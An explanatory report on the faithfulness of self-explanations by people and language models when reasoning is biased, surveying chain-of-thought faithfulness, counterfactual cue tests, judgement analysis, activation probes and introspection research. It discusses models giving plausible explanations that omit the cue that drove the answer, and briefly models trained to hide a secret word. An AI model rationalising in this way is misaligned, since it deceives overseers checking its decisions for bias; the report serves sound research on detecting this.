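# Faithfulness of self-explanations when the underlying reasoning is biased

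## What is a faithful explanation, and what makes reasoning biased?

A self-explanation is the account a person or language model gives of its own decision. Doctors explain their decisions to patients and colleagues, judges publish written reasons, and language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, explain many of their recommendations. A self-explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the decision. Faithfulness matters most when the reasoning is biased, because people checking a decision for bias often have little evidence besides the stated reasons.

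Two men, one aged 45 and the other 65, come to a clinic with chest pain that does not resemble angina (the pain typical of a heart short of blood). Both have a normal resting heart tracing, normal cholesterol, normal blood pressure and a flat ST segment, a feature of the tracing that can be a sign of heart disease. A decider, who could be a doctor or a language model, concludes that the older man has heart disease and the younger does not. When a colleague asks why, the decider cites the chest pain and flat ST segment for the older man, and the normal cholesterol and blood pressure for the younger.

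Each explanation reads well by itself, but together they cannot fully explain the two answers, because every fact they cite is true of both men. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of patients to argue that if the answer changes when only the age changes, age helped determine the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

The explanation is at fault, but that doesn't make the diagnosis wrong or even biased. Heart disease is more common at 65 than at 45, so the older man may well be ill, and a cardiologist who ignored age would do a worse job.

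A decision is correct if it gets the facts right. Separately, it is biased if it was swayed by something that, by the standards of the task, should not have influenced it. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it sounds reasonable to its audience. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness its standard form in computer science, and it stresses that an explanation can have either property without the other.

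Any one of these properties can hold while the other three fail. Suppose a hospital wants to know how much the test results reveal by themselves, so it tells the decider to ignore everything else, including age. The decider then declares a 65-year-old man ill.

| What moved the decider | The truth | The reason given | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| His age | He is ill | "His blood pressure is high" (the file has it as normal) | Only correctness |
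| The test results, weighed properly | He is healthy; the results misled | "His blood pressure is high" | Only freedom from bias |
| His age | He is healthy | "The ST segment is flat" | Only plausibility |
| The red folder his file came in | He is healthy | "The folder was red" | Only faithfulness |

The red folder is a silly reason, and a colleague might refuse to believe it, but it is the true one. People tend to grade explanations by whether they would make good arguments, which doesn't test whether they are true. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu, under which a sound argument for the right answer, such as a textbook might contain, does not describe how a particular model got there. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a wrong decision needs explaining just as much as a right one. In their example of the harm caused by mistaking a plausible explanation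 for a faithful one, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. They say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and one could argue that it leaves the judge worse off than no explanation at all.

Nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes for models.

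### Complete and sound explanations

An explanation can misrepresent how an answer was reached by omitting facts that affected it or by citing facts that did not. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation complete if it credits every fact that had a causal effect on the answer, and sound if every fact it credits had such an effect. For example, if age and the ST segment affected the answer but the explanation cites the ST segment and cholesterol, it is incomplete because it omits age and unsound because cholesterol had no effect.

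The explanations from the clinic are certainly incomplete. They may still be sound. If the decider would have cleared the older man had his ST segment been normal, then the ST segment did matter, and citing it was accurate. An account can consist entirely of factors that really counted and mislead by leaving out the one that separated the two patients. (Some authors use "sound" for reasoning that is logically or legally correct, which is another property altogether.)

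People who study chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, disagree about how much an omission should count against an explanation's faithfulness. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, require a faithful explanation to disclose every critical cause of the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a text unfaithful because it omits a factor. They argue that any short text has to compress a large computation, so a missing factor may show only that the text is incomplete.

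The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues do not ask for every internal step, and Zaman and Srivastava do not hold that all such texts are faithful. Part of the disagreement is over what "faithful" means. This is easier to handle if we count incompleteness as one way of falling short of faithfulness and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose. Leaving out a detail that barely mattered would then be a much smaller shortfall than leaving out a patient's age when it changed the diagnosis.

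### Bias depends on the standards of the task

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an old, neutral sense to mean deviation from a standard. Standards can be statistical, moral or legal, and the same conduct can meet one and breach another, so calling conduct biased conveys little without naming the standard. Reasoning is biased when it is influenced by a factor that, by the standards of the task, should not affect the decision.

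A cue is any piece of information in a case that may affect the decision, such as a symptom, a patient's age or a hint in a question. Using the same cue can be legitimate in one decision and biased in another. Age helps a doctor judge whether a patient has heart disease, and medicine allows its use. Luo and colleagues reprint an example from earlier work in which two people, aged 54 and 26, apply for a nursing job. An employer might take age as a rough sign of experience, but if the law or the hiring rules exclude age, relying on it is a bias even if older nurses do perform better on average.

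Predictive value therefore does not settle whether using a piece of information is biased. Danks and London point out that an algorithm that uses legally protected information deviates from the legal standard, while one that ignores it may deviate from the statistical standard by discarding something relevant. Someone has to choose which standard applies, and many disputes about whether a decision was biased are disputes about that choice.

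The philosopher Thomas Kelly has a wider definition, on which a bias is any systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects with the example of a basketball referee who consistently blames the attacker for a kind of collision that is the defender's fault, whichever team is attacking. His errors are systematic, yet he seems incompetent rather than biased. The critic is more convincing here, because the referee misapplies a rule but isn't swayed by anything irrelevant, such as the colour of a shirt. Kelly's related idea of symmetry is more useful for this report. An unbiased decider treats like cases alike, and the context determines which similarities matter. For example, two men who differ only in age count as alike only if age is irrelevant to the task.

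Bias in this sense is a property of the process, and a biased process can still produce a correct outcome. A reviewer of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of someone who polls a single city without knowing that it is representative of the whole United States. Polling one city is a poor way to learn about a country, even though the result is accurate in this case. Similarly, a decider who relies on a forbidden cue can reach the right verdict, and an inspector who looks only at verdicts won't detect the bias.

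### Accounts given during, after and in public

A doctor who thinks aloud while reading a patient's file is speaking as the decision forms, and the words may even influence it. Explaining the same diagnosis a week later is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) limits introspection to mental states that are present or very recent, so even knowing what you were thinking about on yesterday's walk requires memory. The doctor's later account mixes recollection with reconstruction, and by then the doctor also knows which diagnosis the account has to fit.

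A public justification has a different purpose from a report of how someone reached a decision. A court's judgment sets out the facts, statutes and precedents that can support the result, for the parties, the appeal courts and future litigants. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification, persuasion, teaching and assigning blame among the purposes of explanation. A judge who reaches the result first and finds the grounds afterwards need not be deceiving anyone, provided that readers take the judgment as a claim that the law supports the result. Faithfulness becomes an issue when someone reads the judgment as a report of what led the judge to that result.

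Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar distinction when discussing models that account for human choices. A coherent rationale can be useful for communication, but calling it an explanation of the decision requires evidence that it tracks what produced the decision. Justifying a decision with acceptable reasons that did not produce it is usually called rationalisation, whether or not the person is aware of doing so.

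### How a language model produces an answer and its reasons

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a word or smaller. It runs the text so far through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. This process produces both the words "heart disease" and the reasons given for them.

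Barez and colleagues illustrate chain of thought with the school problem of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes that it needs the third side, adds 25 and 144 to get 169, takes the square root to get 13, and sums the three sides to reach 30. The written 13 informs the reader and also becomes part of the input for every later token, so the model can build on it. Many models now write a long working text like this and then a shorter explanation for the user, so one answer can come with two self-explanations.

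The chain of thought may not be a full record of the computation, because the original question also stays in the input. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two routes from the question to an answer, one through the chain of thought and one that bypasses it. A model could write three sensible sentences about the ST segment while the number 65 in the input directly influences its final answer.

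A cue can also influence the answer through the chain of thought without being mentioned in it, a possibility that Zaman and Srivastava emphasize. For example, the patient's age might affect which findings the model chooses to write about, and those findings might then lead to the diagnosis. In that case, the model does use its chain of thought, but the text never mentions age. Jia and colleagues call a chain of thought complete if the question adds almost no information about the answer for someone who already has the chain of thought. The chain of thought in this example could meet that definition, but it fails Luo and colleagues' definition because age had an effect that the text doesn't acknowledge.

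A model's written explanation also differs in form from its computation. Barez and colleagues give the example of dividing 24 by 3, where a model may recall the answer as a memorised fact, match it to the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division, all at the same time. A line of prose can follow only one of these routes. They acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models, but they expect it to hold for larger ones with the same basic design.

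The opposing view is that a model cannot solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps, so the text is part of the computation. Because of this possibility, Barez and colleagues recommend judging chain of thought task by task. Classifying a patient from a few lines of notes is probably not a hard problem in this sense, since a model can answer without writing any steps, so any steps it does write play a smaller role in producing the answer.

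An explanation that a model writes after its answer is even less closely tied to the computation behind that answer, because the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. The model generates the explanation token by token, as it did the answer, with the answer now part of its input. Nothing in this process forces the explanation to describe the earlier computation.

### Access and inference

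A decider could know what drove its own decision through direct access or through inference. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an everyday example of direct access: people know that they are hungry without having to observe their own behaviour. Inference uses evidence that an outsider could also use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people who notice that they keep driving across town for Thai food and conclude that they like it. A friend who knew about the drives could conclude the same.

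Philosophers who accept that people have direct access to their sensations often deny that they have such access to the grounds of their decisions. Psychologists also disagree about this. According to Von Eckhardt (2017), *Introspection, psychology of*, Nisbett and Wilson hold that people who report on the processes behind their decisions draw on an implicit common-sense theory, while Ericsson and Simon have tried to specify the conditions under which verbal reports are reliable.

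*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out three conditions for a language model to have genuine access to its internal state. The model's description of the state must be accurate. The description must also depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Finally, that dependence must run inside the model rather than through the model reading its own earlier output. A model that describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) adds that a model with access to its own state should report on that state better than a different model that sees the same text.

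A decider can explain its decision faithfully without access to its own reasoning. One that says "his age counted against him" may only be inferring this from knowing that age matters in heart disease, and still be right. Such inferences are correct as long as the decider reasons the way a textbook or common sense would predict. But a bias is a factor that the standards of the task exclude, so a decider that infers its reasons from those standards will tend to leave the bias out.

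## How can a stated reason be checked against what drove the decision?

If an explanation omits a bias, asking for the explanation again probably won't reveal it, so testers need other evidence of what drove the decision. They can change the case and see whether the decision changes, or look for patterns across many decisions. With a language model, they can also alter its written reasoning or measure its internal activity. Each method can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful, or the reverse, so the details of the method matter.

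### Changing one cue

The comparison of the two men with chest pain was a small counterfactual test. In this kind of test, the tester records the decision on a case, changes one cue and records the decision again. If the decision changes, the tester checks whether the explanation mentions the cue.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. When asked why, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The tester then inserts the word "secretly", and the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy. If the model still writes about a generous colleague, its explanation doesn't match its answer.

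Cheah and colleagues score each case on two yes-or-no variables. Influence is 1 if the edit changed the decision and 0 if it did not, and mention is 1 if the explanation cites the edit. Suppose a tester inserts a cue into 100 cases, with these results:

| | Explanation mentions the cue | Explanation omits the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Cue changed the decision | 15 | 5 |
| Cue changed nothing | 40 | 40 |

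Many studies use only the top row to report the acknowledgement rate, the share of explanations that admit the cue's influence. Here it is 15 out of 20, or 75%, but the model also cites the cue in half of the cases where the cue made no difference. A measure called Phi-CCT uses all four cells to calculate the correlation between influence and mention, which here is (15 × 40 − 5 × 40) / √(20 × 80 × 55 × 45), or about 0.2. A model that cited every inserted cue would have a perfect acknowledgement rate but, according to Cheah and colleagues, a correlation of zero.

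Checking whether an explanation mentions a cue is a crude measure, because the explanation can mention the cue and still misstate its effect. For example, it might call an older man's age reassuring when his age counted against him. The test also covers only the cues that testers think to change, and few would think to change something like a red folder.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) have an AI agent look for odd behaviour in a model's responses to ordinary requests and then run 5 to 15 experiments on each oddity. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. When the agent renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error dropped to 1 in 30, which showed that the names had misled the model. An investigation like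 this costs a dollar or two.

Researchers can sometimes use the explanation itself to decide what to change in the input. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had models choose among candidates, such as films, using short profiles, and then say what was missing from a profile they had rejected. One model said it had ruled out a film because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death and asked again, and the model switched to that film. This approach tests whether a cited reason affected the choice, whereas most counterfactual tests look for reasons the model didn't cite.

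Any test that changes one cue at a time has trouble with decisions that have several sufficient causes. For example, a doctor might diagnose heart disease in anyone who is over 60 or has typical angina. If a patient is 65 and has typical angina, the diagnosis stands when the tester lowers only his age to below 60, and also when the tester removes only the angina. The test detects no influence from either cue, so it would count the doctor's accurate explanation ("he's over 60 and he has angina") as unsound on both points. Cheah and colleagues call a factor necessary only if it alters the decision, and neither cue is necessary here.

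Testers can address this by changing cues together as well as separately. Removing both the age and the angina would reverse the diagnosis and reveal the rule. Ten yes-or-no cues have 1,024 combinations, so in practice testers try only a few.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

A language model's software usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same file can produce different diagnoses on different runs. If a model calls a patient ill in 60% of runs, two runs on the same file will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A tester who ran the model once with the age at 45 and once at 65 could easily mistake such a disagreement for an effect of age. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues therefore argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that a single run should never count as definitive evidence about faithfulness.

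Repetition deals with much of this. Karvonen and colleagues collect 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They count an edit as having an effect only if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changes the rate by 15 points or less.

A model's sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with, and it remains even when the software always picks the most probable token. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change an answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, the model changed its answer on 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without the paraphrases, a tester would have concluded that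 gender decided about one answer in seven, and would have faulted every explanation of those answers that didn't mention it.

Yang and colleagues propose comparing every edit of interest with a harmless rewording of the same size. The sizes need to match because heavier rewording changes more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded tokens rose from 5% to 60%. They also found that allowing for random variation between runs is not enough. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model they tested, the edit had a larger effect than rerunning the same prompt, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was not clearly larger than that of a paraphrase.

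Yang and colleagues tested whether this strict comparison could still detect real effects. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male, the answers changed in 87% of cases for one model and 96% for another, far above the paraphrase rate. The method also detected a subtle bias when models had to say whether a biography belonged to a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Hardly any answers changed, because the models were usually very confident, so the effect was clear only in the probabilities.

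Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrase comparison is imperfect, because a small rewording of a clinical note can change how reliable the patient sounds. Some paraphrases therefore have real effects, which makes the baseline too high. When changing the patient's gender has no more effect than a paraphrase, the test has failed to separate the two, and gender may still have mattered somewhat. Sensitivity to paraphrasing is still a serious problem for judging a single explanation, because if harmless rewording changes one answer in seven, one changed answer is weak evidence about any cue.

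Some edits cause a worse problem than noise because they make the case unrealistic. Changing "male" to "female" in the file of a man with prostate cancer produces an impossible patient, and the model may react to the contradiction. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite findings that models still predict whether a text is positive or negative after every word expressing sentiment has been deleted, and that altered inputs can cause models to refuse. Mayne and colleagues avoid artificial edits by taking their altered cases from real datasets, so each has a combination of features that actually occurred.

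Rastogi's study has the most thorough controls for this. Besides adding the missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile, he tried adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and he tested both sentences in the profile of another candidate not mentioned in the model's explanation. In a run with three models and 387 items, the missing fact switched the choice to the rejected candidate more often than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio about 3.6), which supports the stated reasons. However, the same comparison was not significant in a run with three other models or in one with six candidates instead of four. The study's strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence shifted the choice more when added to the profile criticized in the explanation than when added elsewhere. Part of the apparent response to the stated reason may therefore be a response to any edit to that profile.

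### Estimating cue weights from many decisions

Counterfactual tests are awkward with people, because a doctor who sees the same file twice with only the age changed is likely to notice. Judgement analysis, which psychologists developed to study people, uses many different cases instead. The decider judges each case, and the analyst fits a statistical model that predicts the judgements from cues such as age. The simplest model is a linear regression, which multiplies each cue's value by a weight and adds the results. The decider then reports how much each cue counted, and the analyst compares these reported weights with the model's. The agreement between them is called the decider's self-insight.

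Suppose the analysis of a doctor's diagnoses gives these results:

| Cue | Weight fitted from decisions | Weight the doctor reports |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| ST segment | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cholesterol | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The usual measure of agreement is the correlation r. The fitted and reported weights both average one third. For each cue, we multiply the fitted weight's difference from that average by the reported weight's difference, then add the three products: −0.062 − 0.009 + 0.008 = −0.063. The square root of the product of the two columns' summed squared differences is 0.127, and dividing by it gives r = −0.5. The doctor's report is worse than uninformative, mostly because it puts the most important cue last.

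A high correlation can also be misleading. If the doctor had reported weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, r would be above 0.99, even though the report greatly understates the weight given to age. This is because correlation depends on the relative spacing of the weights, not on how far apart they are. It is also very unstable with only three cues.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, use a modern version of the method. Their participants imagined buying a house and made 14 choices, each among three homes that differed in commute, size, mortgage cost, school quality, attractiveness and lot size. A statistical model estimated from these choices how much each person valued every level of every attribute. An attribute's weight is the gap in value between its best and worst levels, as a percentage of the sum of all six gaps. If the gap for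 commuting is 3 points and the sum is 10, commuting gets a weight of 30. Participants then divided 100 points among the attributes to show how much each had counted in their choices. The instructions stressed that they should not report what they cared about in general.

When weights must sum to 100, raising one forces others down, which by itself creates correlations. Cash and Oppenheimer remove this constraint by taking the logarithm of each weight and subtracting the person's average logarithm. They also measure the distance between the two sets of weights, which would catch the understated age in the example above. Finally, they count how often the two sets would predict different choices. With three homes, the predictions should differ two thirds of the time for someone choosing at random.

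Fitted weights are estimates, and a poor estimate can make an accurate report look wrong. When participants repeated the task a day or two later, their two sets of fitted weights correlated at only 0.47 on average. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated that the correlation would have been 0.75 if everyone had applied their first-day preferences perfectly on the second day, so much of the instability came from people choosing inconsistently. If that inconsistency is pure noise, a standard formula implies that even a person who knew their own stable weights exactly would report weights that correlated with the fitted ones at only about 0.69, the square root of 0.47. A moderate correlation between reported and fitted weights in a study like this can therefore still reflect quite good self-insight.

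Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe how judgement analysts divide the variation in a person's judgements into a part that the cues explain, R², and a remainder, 1 − R², which they treat as inconsistency. The remainder is only inconsistency if the fitted model has the right form.

A linear model assumes that cues add up, but some people decide by checklist. A doctor might diagnose heart disease if the ST segment is flat and consider age only if it isn't. A regression will still produce weights for this doctor, and may predict the diagnoses well, but an honest description of the checklist won't match those weights. Doherty and colleagues say that hundreds of studies have found these models useful even where they don't reflect the mental operations behind a judgement. That supports using the models as predictors, but it doesn't justify treating them as the truth when grading someone's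 self-report.

It is better to fit several kinds of model and also ask people which method they used. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* does this. It checks people's reports of their method, including any shortcuts they took, and their reports of the weights.

Another difficulty is that cues are often correlated in real life. Older patients tend to have higher blood pressure, and if the two always rose together, you couldn't tell from past decisions which one a doctor was using. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* had this problem when studying nurses. It used real patient cases to keep the task realistic, but strong correlations between cues made their relative importance hard to work out. More cases would help, but nurses who get bored may start judging differently. Cash and Oppenheimer avoided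 the problem by combining attributes at random. This makes some combinations less realistic, since a large, attractive house in a good school district usually isn't cheap.

Even well-estimated weights describe a set of decisions, so they are a poor check on the explanation given for one of them. They can show that a doctor relies heavily on age in general, but not that age decided a particular man's case. The weights also depend on which cases are in the set. If all the patients were between 60 and 65, age would get little weight however much the doctor cared about it.

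### Predicting decisions on altered cases

An explanation that describes how someone decides should help other people predict what that person will decide next. Simulatability is the degree to which it does. In the version that Mayne and colleagues use, an observer, itself a language model, sees a case, the decision and an altered case, and predicts the decision on the altered case. The observer does this once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised gain is

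(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third, because they removed a third of the observer's errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative gain means the explanations misled the observer. When the observer does well without any explanation, small changes in accuracy have large effects on the gain. For example, going from 98% to 99% is a gain of one half. Mayne and colleagues warn that the measure becomes noisy in that range.

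This test is more demanding than counting mentions, because an explanation that mentions age but gets its effect backwards will mislead the observer. The altered cases can also differ in more than one cue, which allows some check on how cues combine.

The choice of altered cases largely determines what the score means. Mayne and colleagues take an example from earlier work in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. If the observer must then predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer has to guess what the model believes about dollar bills, because the explanation doesn't mention them. Mayne and colleagues therefore use altered cases that differ from the original in at most two features.

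A cue that never varies among the altered cases cannot affect the score. A decider influenced by red folders could leave them out of every explanation without lowering its score, as long as the folder stayed red. The measure can also give euphemisms too much credit. Suppose the rules forbid using age, and the decider attributes its diagnosis to "lifetime strain on the heart". An observer who works out that this means age will predict well, so the gain will be high, even though the explanation hides the forbidden cue from anyone who takes it at face value. The score also depends on how well the observer uses what it reads, which is why Mayne and colleagues average over five observers. They found positive gains for all 18 models they tested.

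### Editing the reasoning

If a model writes a chain of thought before answering, a tester can change that text and let the model continue from the altered version. Yang and colleagues mention three such changes from 2023 work by Lanham and colleagues: cutting the text short, paraphrasing it and inserting a mistake.

A model is working out the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres, and a tester changes the 13 in its written reasoning to 15. If the model then answers 32 instead of 30, it used the number in the text. If it still answers 30, there are at least two possible explanations. It may have worked out the answer separately and ignored the text, or it may have read the text, noticed the mistake and corrected it. These explanations lead to nearly opposite conclusions about whether the text matters. Deleting a step is similarly ambiguous, because a model can often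 redo a short missing calculation.

Even a clear result shows only whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, which Cheah and colleagues distinguish from whether the reasoning reflects how the model decided. If age affects the diagnosis only by steering which findings the model writes about, the chain of thought would pass this test without ever mentioning age. The test can therefore expose reasoning that the answer does not depend on, but it cannot show that the reasoning is complete. It also cannot check explanations written after the answer.

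### Evidence from inside a model

Researchers can also measure a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. The strongest evidence of this kind comes from changing the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A pattern of activity associated with Texas appeared before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that pattern with one associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the pattern represented, the answer should not have changed in that way.

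In principle, a researcher could use the same method in the clinic by leaving the patient's file unchanged, altering only the model's internal activity that represents the patient's age, and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. This would avoid the trouble with wording. But Šekrst and Geld note that tracing the path from Dallas to Austin took a lot of human effort for a single prompt. It also required a substitute model, trained to imitate the original but with parts that researchers can inspect, and the researchers manipulated patterns in the substitute rather than in the original.

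Newer tools translate activations into text. A natural language autoencoder uses two adapted copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. For several Claude models, the rebuilt activations capture about 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

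Šekrst and Geld object that accurately rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it is true. A library's shelf mark, for example, identifies a book without describing its plot. They add that each of these tools reads a single layer, and that the developers backed up their main findings with other methods. In one check, the developers edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the difference back into activity and fed it to the model. The model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. Checks like this are convincing because they don't rely on the description being true.

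Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read a model's activations help to explain its ordinary behaviour. They gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change what the model did. The agent did no better when it could also use any of three such tools, including a natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cue and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

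The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier studies of models trained to hide something, such as a secret word. The hidden concept stood out in those studies because it appeared nowhere in the prompt. In a test for age bias, however, the patient's age is in the prompt, so finding it in the activations shows little more than that the model has read the file. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the activations lack the causal information or whether better tools could extract it.

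### When accuracy counts as introspection

Even a decision-maker that passes all these tests may only have inferred its reasons, and a colleague who had read the same files might have given the same ones.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, proposed that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a control for testing this proposal. Participants in an experiment report what influenced them, while a separate group of observers reads only a description of the situation and predicts how the participants would react. If the participants are consistently more accurate, they must be drawing on something the observers lack. Otherwise, their accuracy is no evidence of introspection, because common sense would have been enough.

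The control works only if both sides have the same outside evidence. A doctor may describe her own habits better than a stranger can because she has seen herself make thousands of diagnoses, and a colleague who had watched them all might do just as well. Researchers can give language models the same evidence. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on records of how prompt edits had changed the behaviour of one of them. That model should have predicted better if it had private information to add, but the other model matched it. Mayne and colleagues use a different control, comparing a model's explanations with those of other models that gave the same answer, and they found that the model's own explanations had an advantage.

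Two models may also behave alike because they learned from similar data, so one can describe the other well without access to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) accounts for this by measuring how similar the models are. In its tests, the models' reports matched their own behaviour no better than that similarity would predict.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's self-report must be more reliable than an outside observer's judgment to count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* responds with an example involving temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. A model can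 write a sentence, notice that it reads strangely and conclude that its temperature must be high. The setting did help to cause the report, but anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from the sentence. That paper therefore requires introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* recounts experiments in which models' reports of their temperature followed the style of the text more than the actual setting, and a different model could judge the temperature equally well.

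The stricter definition is more useful for finding hidden biases, since a report that an outsider could have produced adds nothing to what outsiders can already find out. It is also hard to satisfy. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews studies that compare a model with one equally informed outsider, and relays the objection that even if the model beats that outsider, a better one might do as well as the model.

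When a decider and an observer identify the cause of a decision equally well, the result is harder to interpret than when the decider does better. The decider may have had direct access to a reason that the observer guessed, and both would be right about a reason as obvious as age in heart disease. The comparison is more informative when nobody would guess the true cause. If a decider reports being swayed by a file's red folder, and observers who have seen the same file never suggest the folder, the decider is much less likely to have just made a lucky inference.

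## How accurately do people report how they decided?

In the 1970s, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Differences in knit or weave couldn't explain this preference, because all four pairs were the same. When the interviewers asked people why they had chosen a pair, nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

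Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, while trying to influence people with the smell of the garments. They generally picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about their reasons, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in daily life. But most of the influences they expected to work had no effect, and their predictions of what would sway participants were no more accurate than the participants' own reports.

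In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example that came to mind in various categories. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. On average, learning the related pairs doubled how often students gave the target words, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but hardly ever mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

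People also report influences that weren't there. Nisbett and Wilson showed some students a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on how the students rated the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

### Explaining yourself as an observer would

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a decision by using their culture's theories of cause and effect to judge which influences are plausible, rather than by remembering how they made it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties. On this account, he uses his private knowledge only for a quick final check, such as making sure that the guests weren't people he strongly dislikes.

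If so, someone who knows only the outline of the situation should explain the decision roughly as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee during her interview, had been in a car accident, and would be meeting the reader later. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

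| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with the facts' actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants described the influences on their intelligence ratings almost perfectly, but their descriptions of what influenced their other ratings had almost no accuracy. The observers did equally well on intelligence (0.98) and about as badly on the rest. Nisbett and Wilson argue that this is because the culture has fairly clear standards for judging intelligence, such as a good academic record, but much less clear ones for what makes us like someone.

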